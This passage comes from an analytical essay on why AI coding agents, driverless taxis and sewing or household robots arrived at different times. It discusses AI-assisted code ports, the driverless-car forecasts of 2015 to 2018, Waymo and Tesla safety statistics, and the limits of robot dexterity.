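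None of the code worked at first. In the first full run of the automatic tests, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, once it passed every test on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The tests make over a million checks. He later found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But the port is in use. He reports that Anthropic's coding tool has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found that his copy of the tool contained a Bun version number later than any public release.

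GitHub similarly used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust. Toub, the engineer in charge, described the project in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (September 2026). His team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions throughout. The work took 128 separate changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub advertised it as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that this is true only in a narrow sense, since colleagues reviewed the work and built parts of it. He also notes that no human read all the new code.

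| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

The estimates in the last row come from the people who led the ports, and nobody can check them. Even if they are several times too high, the savings are still large.

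A port avoids much of the old specification problem because the existing program already defines what the new one should do. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) makes this point and adds that agents tend to miss hidden behaviour in the old system. With new software, people often discover what they want only by trying it, so there is less to check it against.

Good tests matter too. Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines in one month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line system in months. Sumner's port of Bun added about a million lines in 11 days, so the pace is no longer far-fetched, but Bun had unusually thorough tests, and many old bank and government systems have few.

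Automatic programming has therefore arrived for translating well-tested programs, but only in part for turning a loose request into code that an expert would accept without corrections.

### Did demand set the date?

Demand for automatic programming was strong in 1955, 1985 and 2015, so it cannot explain why coding agents appeared in the 2020s. The arrival of the enabling methods explains the timing much better. OpenAI trained Codex four years after Google researchers introduced the transformer, and the Bun port came less than two years after o1. Demand for automatic programming also did not produce most of what made these systems possible. Programmers published the code these systems learned from to share it with one another, and the transformer came out of work on machine translation.

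Defenders of the demand inference can reply that demand sped up the last stage, and they are probably right. Once Codex worked, GitHub could sell it as an assistant, and customers' money gave laboratories a reason to concentrate on code. Progress was then very fast. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), the basic mechanics of an agent barely worked when Cognition built Devin in early 2024. By July 2026 Cognition's head of research trusted Claude Fable 5 to run overnight. (Anthropic published this as a customer story, so it had a reason to choose a satisfied customer.) Without paying customers, the same progress might have taken years longer, though nobody can measure how many.

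Money had this effect because the barrier had already weakened. For general automatic programming, the productivity of spending (α in Myers and Pauly's equation for drugs) was close to zero in 1982, and Japan's ¥50 billion bought little. By 2024 a laboratory could buy computing power, use it to generate millions of attempts that a computer could check, and use those attempts to produce a better model.

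Demand also doesn't explain why coding agents have gone furthest with ports, which are existing programs rewritten in another language. Businesses want new software at least as much, and they seldom used to pay for ports at all. With a port, agents can compare their work with a program that already runs. Ports may also be easier for other reasons, such as requiring fewer design decisions.

The history of automatic programming could also mislead sceptics. In 2015, sixty years of broken promises could have led someone to conclude that computers would not write substantial programs for decades, but those failures involved methods that did not learn from millions of existing programs. By 2021, Codex was solving more than a quarter of its test problems on the first attempt, which was much better evidence of what was coming than either the earlier failures or the size of the market.

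## Driverless cars: missed dates, failed companies and a working service

A driverless car carries passengers or goods with nobody in the driver's seat. Between 2015 and 2018, carmakers and technology companies promised such cars within a few years, but they missed their dates, and several gave up after spending billions of dollars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now provides more than a million driverless taxi rides a month. Coding agents could learn from millions of failed attempts, but a driving mistake can kill someone, and the most dangerous situations are too rare to practise often on real roads.

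### What human drivers cost

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, set out the case for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They wrote that crashes killed about 32,000 Americans a year and injured more than two million. The economic and social costs could exceed $800 billion in a single year, and human error caused more than 90 percent of crashes.

Much of that is need rather than demand, in Mowery and Rosenberg's terms, because someone who hails a taxi doesn't pay for the crashes it avoids. But companies already pay drivers' wages. In 2015 about 1.7 million Americans drove heavy trucks for a median wage of around $40,000, or roughly $70 billion a year in total, in an industry with revenue of over $700 billion. Uber's customers spent about $20 billion in 2016, most of which went to drivers. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous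 Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told Congress that by some estimates a shared driverless car could cost 30 to 90 percent less per mile than owning a car or taking taxis.

In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek cited a McKinsey estimate that the industry had spent about $100 billion on driverless vehicles.

### Nine forecasts

In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced that the company would have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, by 2021. It would carry ride-hailing passengers first and go on sale to the public later (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). *Look ma, no hands*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported at the time that other companies had also chosen 2021.

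| Date | Company | Forecast or target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | In 2017 its cars still needed a driver's supervision |
| Jul 2016 | BMW, with Intel and Mobileye | Fully automated driving in production cars by 2021 | BMW's new electric flagship of 2021 had only driver assistance |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford never launched them |
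| Aug 2016 | nuTonomy | Driverless taxi service in Singapore in 2018 | No commercial service by then |
| Sep 2016 | Lyft | Most of its rides in driverless cars within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| Oct 2016 | Tesla | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without human control by the end of 2017 | Not done by then |
| Nov 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
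| Mar 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 |
| May 2018 | Waymo | Public driverless service in Phoenix that year | Service began in December with people at the wheel, and driverless rides opened to the public in October 2020 |

In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, Brooks (2023) reproduced a longer list of executives' forecasts, which he had collected in 2017. By the time he published *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), 18 of the 20 had fallen due, and he judged that none had come true on time or since. It is hard to dispute that the forecasts missed their dates, but whether any have come true since depends on what counts as driverless.

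Some of these statements were targets rather than predictions, and executives had investors and recruits to impress. But they also spent billions on the same plans, so they probably meant at least some of what they said. The errors also varied widely. Waymo opened its Phoenix service less than two years late, while other companies never delivered anything.

### Rare events and easy demonstrations

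A driverless car uses cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Many times a second, its software identifies what is nearby, predicts how each vehicle and person will move, and chooses a path. By the mid-2010s, several companies had cars that could do this well on an ordinary street on an ordinary day.

The barrier was handling unusual situations. Brooks describes a Waymo coming down his steep San Francisco street towards a delivery truck whose driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks blocked it on foot each time. A human driver would have seen what was going on and turned around.

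An example with invented numbers shows why such cases take so long to fix. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that a car can't handle, and each comes up once in 10 million miles. The car will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. Google's test cars drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, far enough to meet only about 12 percent of the 1,000 kinds. If engineers had fixed every kind they saw, the car would still have met one it couldn't handle about every 11,000 miles, so six years of testing would have made little visible difference. After 30 million miles, they would have seen and fixed 95 percent of the kinds, and the car would meet one it couldn't handle only every 200,000 miles.

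Companies later reduced the problem with simulation, in which software can replay a rare event thousands of times with variations. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation. Better neural networks also helped cars recognise objects and predict movements, and lidar became much cheaper. (Simulation is less help with situations that no engineer has imagined and no car has recorded.)

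A successful demonstration is very weak evidence that a driverless car is safe enough to sell. A car that makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles would be far too dangerous, but it would complete a 20-mile demonstration without one 98 percent of the time (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98). Human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so a car as good as they are would complete the same trip more than 99.99 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so watching the demonstration should hardly change anyone's view of which kind of car it is.

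Kalra similarly argues that passing a driving test shows that a person or a car has basic skills, but doesn't prove that either will be safe. Examiners can rely on a short test for people partly because people already have years of experience of how the world works.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and a company wants to show that its cars are at least as safe. If the cars have a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

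(1 − p)^n

The usual standard of 95 percent confidence requires a record so clean that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of achieving it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If *p* is one in 100 million, *n* is about 300 million miles. One fatal crash during those miles raises the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

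Kalra and Paddock used the actual American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. They also worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it was real. The times in the table are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

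| | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| At least as safe as human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| 20 percent safer, allowing for failures | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

These miles are needed to prove that a car is safe, and a car could be safe long before anyone had proved it. Far fewer miles are needed if the cars are much safer than human drivers rather than slightly safer. But in 2016 no company could have shown by road testing that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers did, and anyone forecasting when cars would be that safe had very little data. More money could have paid for more cars and more miles, but a large fleet on public roads would have exposed other people to the risk that the company was trying to measure.

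### Argo and Cruise close, and Waymo continues

Ford announced in 2017 that it would invest $1 billion in Argo AI, a new company whose founders had worked at Google and Uber. Volkswagen later added $2.6 billion in cash and other assets. Argo tested cars in several American cities, but in October 2022 the two carmakers stopped funding it and it closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off", and Ford shifted its work to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner.

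Cruise got much further. General Motors bought it in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. By 2023 it was running driverless taxis in San Francisco and had begun operating in other cities. That October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors halted the service, then ended it for good in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

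RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that public anger over an inevitable crash could stop the whole industry. In this case it stopped only one company, Cruise, whose lack of candour probably hurt it as much as the crash did.

Waymo started earlier than either, as a Google project in 2009. Its owner could bear losses for longer than a carmaker that also had to pay for new electric models. Waymo expanded slowly, testing first with staff at the wheel and then without them before admitting the public. It attracted outside investors too, and Brooks reports that it raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities in 2025. None of this proves that Waymo's engineers were better, and a crash like Cruise's at the wrong moment might have ended its service as well.

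All three companies wanted the same customers and the same savings on wages, so demand cannot explain why only one succeeded. Demand is still part of the reason Alphabet kept paying for 11 years before the public could hail a driverless car.

### Waymo's service in late 2026

Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought Waymo's driverless service to 14 American cities, according to a September report (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counted 13 metropolitan areas. In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

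The best public figures come from California, where companies must report to the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the third quarter as a whole had 3 percent fewer rides than the second. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began returning them only at the end of July. Cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent.

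The safety record is strong. Waymo compared its crash rates over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Counting all crashes regardless of fault, its cars had 82 percent fewer that caused an injury and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

Waymo did this analysis itself, so the method matters. An earlier version, in Waymo's safety data up to March, gives 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.91 for human drivers. The human figure includes an upward correction for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the correction, the human figure would be about 2.7, and Waymo's crash rate would be about 73 percent lower instead of 82 percent, which is still a large difference. The human figures leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each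 city where Waymo drives most. Quartz (2026) reports that some of the research has passed peer review, but also that analysts see a limitation in the cars driving only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

There is less evidence about deaths. By June Waymo had driven nearly the 300 million miles required by the calculation above, but its cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes, which other drivers appear to have caused. If those crashes count, Waymo needs about 630 million miles to meet the same standard.

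### Tesla's late start

Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. Brooks notes that the service had about 30 cars and reported at least seven accidents by October. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars seemed to be running without anyone monitoring them. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers there in September. A day later, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the regulator was looking into it.

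Tesla's safety claims rest on few miles. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim the company made in July. A fleet that crashed as often as the average human driver would have about an even chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash, so the record was no evidence that Tesla's cars were safer than people. Tesla's total had passed one million miles by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), while Waymo's had reached 270 million by June.

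Later reports have been less favorable to Tesla. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, described a petition to the federal safety regulator concerning an estimated 1,000 cars. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes in roughly two months, but without the number of miles driven, this doesn't show the Cybercab is worse than a human driver. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a critic who writes as Motorhead found five cases in the regulator's latest crash reports in which a remote operator had stepped in, and questioned whether the cars were as autonomous as Tesla claimed. Tesla has a working service, but it is several years behind Waymo and its safety is unproven.

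### Does Waymo's service count as arrival?

Brooks thinks Waymo delivered something different from what companies promised. In January 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not count his prediction as wrong, because he marks such cases as "hemming and hawing", his label for something that seems to have happened but differs from what everyone expected.

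Brooks's main reason is that people still help the cars. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists three groups of helpers. Customer agents talk to passengers, and remote staff can tell a confused car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers close doors that passengers have left open, for around $20 a time. In the usual engineering scale of automation, a "level 4" car never needs a person to take over within its permitted area and conditions, and Brooks says everyone meant level 4 in 2018.

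Help from staff can also fail. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars were designed to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. Staff could not keep up with the surge in requests, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

Critics reply that Brooks is holding Waymo to stricter terms than his 2018 prediction set. The prediction applied to a service "even in a restricted geographical area", so he can't count Waymo's limited territory against it. The prediction also didn't mention remote help. Brooks acknowledges that remote staff don't steer. They give high-level instructions, and the car does the driving. He has since agreed to accept services with remote help when he scores another of his predictions, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American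 cities before 2028. That prediction looks safe even so, and the concession is unlikely to change its score.

How often robotaxis need remote help matters more than whether they ever need it. Brooks wrote in January that they were believed to need help every few miles. The California figures that Hubbard analyses show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. The count may miss questions that staff answer while a car is still moving. Even so, if a car needs help only once every 200 miles, one employee can look after many cars, which is a very different job from driving a taxi.

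Brooks is more convincing when he says that the goal has narrowed. "Self-driving car" once suggested a family car that could drive its owner anywhere, but now it usually means a taxi that works in certain parts of certain cities. If a company can redefine its goal after making a forecast, it can eventually claim success with almost any product. A sceptic can likewise deny success by adding conditions after the original ones have been met. Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions also have an advantage over the executives' forecasts because they remain correct if the technology never arrives.

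Some of the narrowing came earlier, though. Ford's target in 2016 was already a ride-hailing service. In 2025, four years after Ford's target date, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox began carrying the public in Las Vegas in vehicles without steering wheels, a service close to what Ford had described.

The capability has arrived in the areas Waymo serves, by the standard of reliability that passengers and regulators set for taxis. It is less clear whether it has arrived at the cost buyers wanted. Waymo no longer pays drivers, but it pays remote staff, cleaners and people who plug in the cars, and nearly half its miles in California earn nothing. Performance in snow is also an open question, because Denver is the only one of the 14 cities that regularly gets a lot of it. People still cannot buy a driverless car and send it anywhere. In freight, the company Aurora began driverless deliveries between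 Dallas and Houston in 2025, but people still drive almost all trucks.

### The optimists of 2016 and the obituaries of 2022

The optimists were right that driverless taxis were possible and that investors would fund them. Their predicted dates were too early, mainly because they assumed that a car that could handle most streets was nearly finished. Bar-Hillel had warned translation researchers against the same mistake in 1960.

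Brooks blames another assumption, that the cars would have to cope with roads as they were. He thinks they could have come much sooner if governments had fitted roads with equipment to guide the cars, as cities do for driverless trains. That may be true, but no government tried it on a large scale, and Waymo managed without it.

In October 2022, the month Argo closed, Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". Anthony Levandowski, who had helped start Google's project, told the magazine that the industry's combined revenue was probably close to zero. The complaint about revenue was fair, but the headline was badly wrong as a forecast. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

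A capability arrives when the first company succeeds, however much money the others have wasted. The sceptics had judged the technology by the whole industry's spending and by the companies that failed. Brooks made a similar mistake about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Eight months later the taxi was carrying passengers, though perhaps not yet on a scale that he would count as realistic deployment.

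In October 2022, anyone in certain suburbs of Phoenix could hail a Waymo with nobody at the wheel, and had been able to for two years. That was better evidence about whether driverless cars would arrive than the money spent or the closures.

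## Robots for sewing and housework: demand still largely unmet

Unlike a driverless car, which has to avoid touching things, a robot that sews or tidies has to handle them constantly. Engineers have worked on automated sewing for more than forty years, but people still guide nearly all clothes through the sewing machine by hand. Robots vacuum the floors of millions of homes, but no robot on sale can take over a household's laundry, cooking and tidying.

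### The size of the market

The International Labour Organization estimated that in 2019 the clothing, textile and footwear industries of Asia and the Pacific employed 65 million people, about three quarters of the world total. In Bangladesh, one of the largest exporters, the minimum wage in garment factories rose in late 2023 to 12,500 taka a month, then about $113. Even if every worker in these industries worldwide earned only that much, their wages would total about $118 billion a year.

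Rich countries would also like to bring sewing work back from abroad. *DARPA issues robot challenge to clothing imports* (Owano, 2012) put American imports of clothes and other sewn goods at about $100 billion a year. Imports now make up more than 97 percent of the clothing sold in the United States, according to Manufacturing USA's *Project Highlight*.

Housework takes far more labour. In 2018 the ILO estimated that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid housework and care every day, worth about $11 trillion a year at minimum wages, or 9 percent of world output. That figure mostly measures need, because nobody pays for those hours and many households couldn't afford to. There is also real demand, since households employ some 76 million domestic workers.

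### Japan builds an automatic sewing plant

In the early 1980s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which also ran the Fifth Generation computer project, began a programme to automate clothing factories. *Activités de R. et D. au Japon* (Ministère de l'Expansion industrielle régionale, 1986) includes a description of the programme by a Canadian official who visited in 1985. The Japanese ministry planned to spend ¥13 billion over eight years, later changed to ¥10 billion over nine. About 600 researchers from three government laboratories and 28 companies took part. They aimed to cut the time to make a garment by more than half and to prove their methods in a pilot plant.

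The researchers tried to avoid handling limp cloth by temporarily stiffening the pieces so that a robot arm could pick them up and fix them to a dummy. A second arm then moved a small sewing head around the dummy, whereas a human worker pushes the cloth through a fixed machine. One laboratory also built a mechanical thumb and forefinger that measured thickness by touch in order to lift only the top piece from a pile.

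In the programme's own *Achievement report for fiscal 1990 on the research and development* (1991), the Japanese state research agency NEDO concluded that the pilot plant had met all its goals and that an unmanned clothing factory was feasible. But clothing companies did not switch to such factories. In *Systematic Survey of Sewing Machine Technology*, Ebata writes that Japan's clothing and sewing industries have since moved abroad, and that sewing machines still make the same two basic stitches as in the nineteenth century.

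The goals concerned what the equipment could do and did not require anyone to show that it could make a shirt for less than a foreign factory charged. The Canadian official had noticed in 1985 that no participating company had asked for a licence to use the results commercially. Japanese textile union officials also doubted that automation could make up for such a large wage gap, and they were right.

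### From Pentagon money to a T-shirt factory

The United States started its own efforts, partly in response to Japan's. In 1987 American government analysts thought engineers had made a fundamental breakthrough in handling single pieces of cloth, and that robotic sewing would soon be ready for commercial use. Starting that year, the Defense Department put $9.2 million into a research centre for clothing manufacture, according to the Apparel Manufacturing Technology Center's *AMTC Final Report* (1994). But by the late 1990s robots had not proved profitable in sewing rooms. Computers had taken over much of the design, pattern layout and cutting, which are easier to automate.

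In 2012 the defence research agency DARPA gave $1.25 million to SoftWear Automation, a company that grew out of the Georgia Institute of Technology. The contract aimed to "produce garments with zero direct labor", according to Live Science's *Pentagon's Robot Sewing Machines Take Aim at China's Factories*. Five years later the Chinese manufacturer Tianyuan Garments agreed to install 21 of SoftWear's automated lines in Arkansas, and its chairman expected labour to cost about 33 cents per T-shirt.

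The factory was due to open in 2018 and didn't. SoftWear's chief executive told The Business of Fashion that the company had struggled with knitted fabric. "We anticipated two years and it's taken us five," he said, and the company still had no working T-shirt factory. Adidas had more success, with robots that could make shoes with woven uppers but not its leather best-sellers. In 2019, Adidas announced that it would close both of its robotic factories.

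Some engineers have gone back to stiffening the cloth. ARM Institute's *Robotic Assembly of Garments* describes a project that coated fabric with a water-soluble plastic so that robots could handle it like a sheet of card. The team later used its system in a face-mask factory built inside a shipping container. *Robotic Sewing System for Fully Automated Fabric Picking, Stacking, Loading, Sewing* describes a system that uses two arms with rollers to pick up thin fabric, stack it and sew it without a special frame for each shape. These advances are useful, but masks and straight seams are much simpler to sew than a shirt.

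In the 1990s, the Japanese company Shima Seiki avoided the problem by building machines that knit whole garments in one piece. One worker can run ten of the machines, and by 2016 about 800 companies used them. The garments need no sewing, but the machines can only make knitwear.

### Why cloth is hard, and why it also has to be cheap

A rigid metal part's placement can be described with six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. A robot that knows them can work out where every hole and edge is. Cloth has no fixed shape, so even a crude description that tracks a grid of 20 by 20 points needs 1,200 numbers, and they change whenever the robot pulls on a corner.

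Cloth folds over itself, which hides parts of it from cameras. Two layers can slip against each other under the needle, and a knitted fabric stretches by an amount that varies from one roll to the next. A person feels the slip or stretch and corrects it without thinking, and can even ease together two edges of slightly different lengths. In a clothing factory, stitching has typically taken less than a quarter of assembly time. Most of the rest is spent picking up, lining up and moving the pieces, so a faster sewing machine saves little time.

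A robot that could do all this would also have to do it cheaply. Suppose it costs $100,000, lasts five years, needs $10,000 of maintenance a year and runs for 6,000 hours a year (all invented figures). That works out to $5 an hour. A worker in Bangladesh on $113 a month, working 48 hours a week, earns about 54 cents an hour, so the robot would have to do the work of more than nine people to be cheaper. It would pay for itself much more easily in the United States, where a sewing machine operator earns around $17 an hour, but few of the jobs are there.

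Cheap labour explains much of the low investment in sewing robots, and a defender of the demand inference could say that it removed the demand. But low foreign wages don't threaten the market for American military uniforms, because the law requires the armed forces to buy clothing made at home. They were spending about $4 billion a year on uniforms in 2012, according to Robohub's *SoftWear Automation awarded $1.25 million DARPA contract* (2012), and people still sew them. This market alone might not repay the cost of developing a robot, because uniforms come in many designs and sizes. Still, SoftWear had customers and money, and its chief executive blamed the fabric for the difficulty.

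### Moravec's observation and the missing data

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because evolution has been refining animals' perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Picking up a sock feels easy because most of the work happens outside our awareness, which also means nobody can write down how to do it.

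The observation has held up well, since AI could translate Bun into another programming language in 11 days while robots still struggled with shirts. But it is only a pattern, so it doesn't imply that physical skills will always come last or show when any capability will arrive.

A shortage of data may explain part of the gap. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person roughly 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. In 2024 the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a leading robot model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or just over a year. The units are not really comparable, but robots clearly had no archive like the huge one language models learned from. Companies are now building one for robots, and in late 2025 Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding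 10,000 hours a week.

Most of this data comes from demonstrations. A person controls the robot remotely, or wears cameras or grippers fitted with sensors while doing a chore. A neural network then learns to predict the next movements from the camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink". Many of these networks were first trained on text and images from the web, so they can recognize a plate before they learn to move one.

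In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that the companies are collecting the wrong data. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes a film of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she can still see the match and move her fingers, but she fumbles and takes four times as long. A video of the first attempt would record her movements but not what she felt.

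He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit them in forms that people could understand. No comparable technology exists for touch. This argument is stronger against training on video alone than against robot learning in general, because developers can add touch sensors. Figure, a humanoid robot company, put them in the fingertips of the robot it introduced in October 2025.

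Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on why towels and T-shirts appear in so many demonstrations. A robot can fold them with a simple pinch, to within one to three centimetres, and can see whether its grip is good. Sewing a sleeve needs much more precision.

### What robots could do in tests

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. Wheeled robots with two arms and simple grippers put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and objects in drawers. The company ran ten trials of each task and scored the share of steps completed. The robots completed many of the steps but still made plenty of mistakes. The company also varied the number of places in the training data, and with about 100, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. This is good evidence that robots can cope with unfamiliar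 rooms, at least when they only have to pick things up and put them down.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got weaker results from an earlier model, π0. They ran a version of it through more than 300 trials in their own laboratory, without training it further. On average, it got 42 percent of the way through a task.

Holson had proposed a "robot Olympics" of fifteen chores that an eight-year-old can do. Physical Intelligence trained a newer model on several of them and reported in December 2025 that the model succeeded in about half of its attempts on average. Its robots went through a door with a lever handle, used a key and washed a greasy pan. They couldn't attempt to hang up a shirt with an inside-out sleeve because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The chores were much harder than putting plates in a sink, but the model had been trained on each one.

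In January 2026 Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher over four minutes without remote control. This went beyond most earlier demonstrations, but it was only one successful run.

A household also needs higher success rates than these. If a robot does ten chores a day and succeeds 90 percent of the time, it fails about once a day, and some failures break a glass or flood a floor.

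### Money, shipments and remote operators

Investors have funded humanoid robots without waiting for better results. Fernholz reports in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics* that Figure alone has raised almost $2 billion since 2022. Shipments have grown too. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, the latest full year, most of them from Chinese companies. Many went to universities, exhibitions and centres where people operate them to record training data, so shipments are a poor measure of useful work.

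The best-documented work is in factories and warehouses, where the objects are rigid and the job hardly changes.

| Robot | Work | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, at a BMW factory | Loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months | The robot, according to Figure |
| Agility Robotics' Digit, at a GXO warehouse | Moved over 100,000 plastic crates by November 2025 | The robot, according to Agility |
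| 1X's NEO, for homes | Household chores, for $20,000, with deliveries promised for 2026 | The robot for some tasks, 1X staff for others |

When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, a person controlled everything it did. The robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A buyer who relies on remote operation is paying a cleaner's wages and letting a stranger see inside the house, without getting the autonomous capability that the demand inference predicted. Remote operation may still be a sensible way to collect data, and some customers may be happy to pay for it.

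Dates have slipped here too. In 2024 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than 1,000 of its Optimus robots working in its factories in 2025. In January 2026 he acknowledged they were not yet doing any significant work there.

### Brooks against the developers

Brooks predicted in 2025 that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He agrees that "economic pull is out there", above all for robots that could help old people in and out of bed. He says that dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic. He expects the improvement to come mainly from special-purpose hands, such as the suction cups that have become very good at picking up parcels.

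He also thinks that full-sized walking robots are too dangerous for homes. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much, and its motors need correspondingly more energy to keep it upright. When it falls, that energy goes into whatever its limbs hit. Lighter robots are safer but can't support a person's weight. 1X replies that NEO's mechanisms make it "uniquely safe and compliant around people".

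Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, gave the developers' best answer on dexterity when he told Fernholz that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level hands. He is probably right. Agility's robot Digit moves crates, which is evidence for his claim and shows that Brooks goes too far when he writes that humanoid robots have not demonstrated any practical work. But moving crates doesn't require the dexterity Brooks was talking about, and most of the $30 trillion in revenue that Musk has said Optimus could generate would have to come from jobs that require it.

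Both sides have a financial interest, since the developers need investors and Brooks co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for the same investment. His forecasting record is also mixed. He predicted that driverless taxis would arrive years later than they did, but he has been closer on robot hands. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030, and by January 2026 he saw little progress in hands with jointed fingers.

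The most optimistic forecasts are much less plausible. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoid robots in 10 percent of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Worldwide shipments were 13,000 in 2025, so they would have to almost quadruple every year for five years, with every robot going to an American home.

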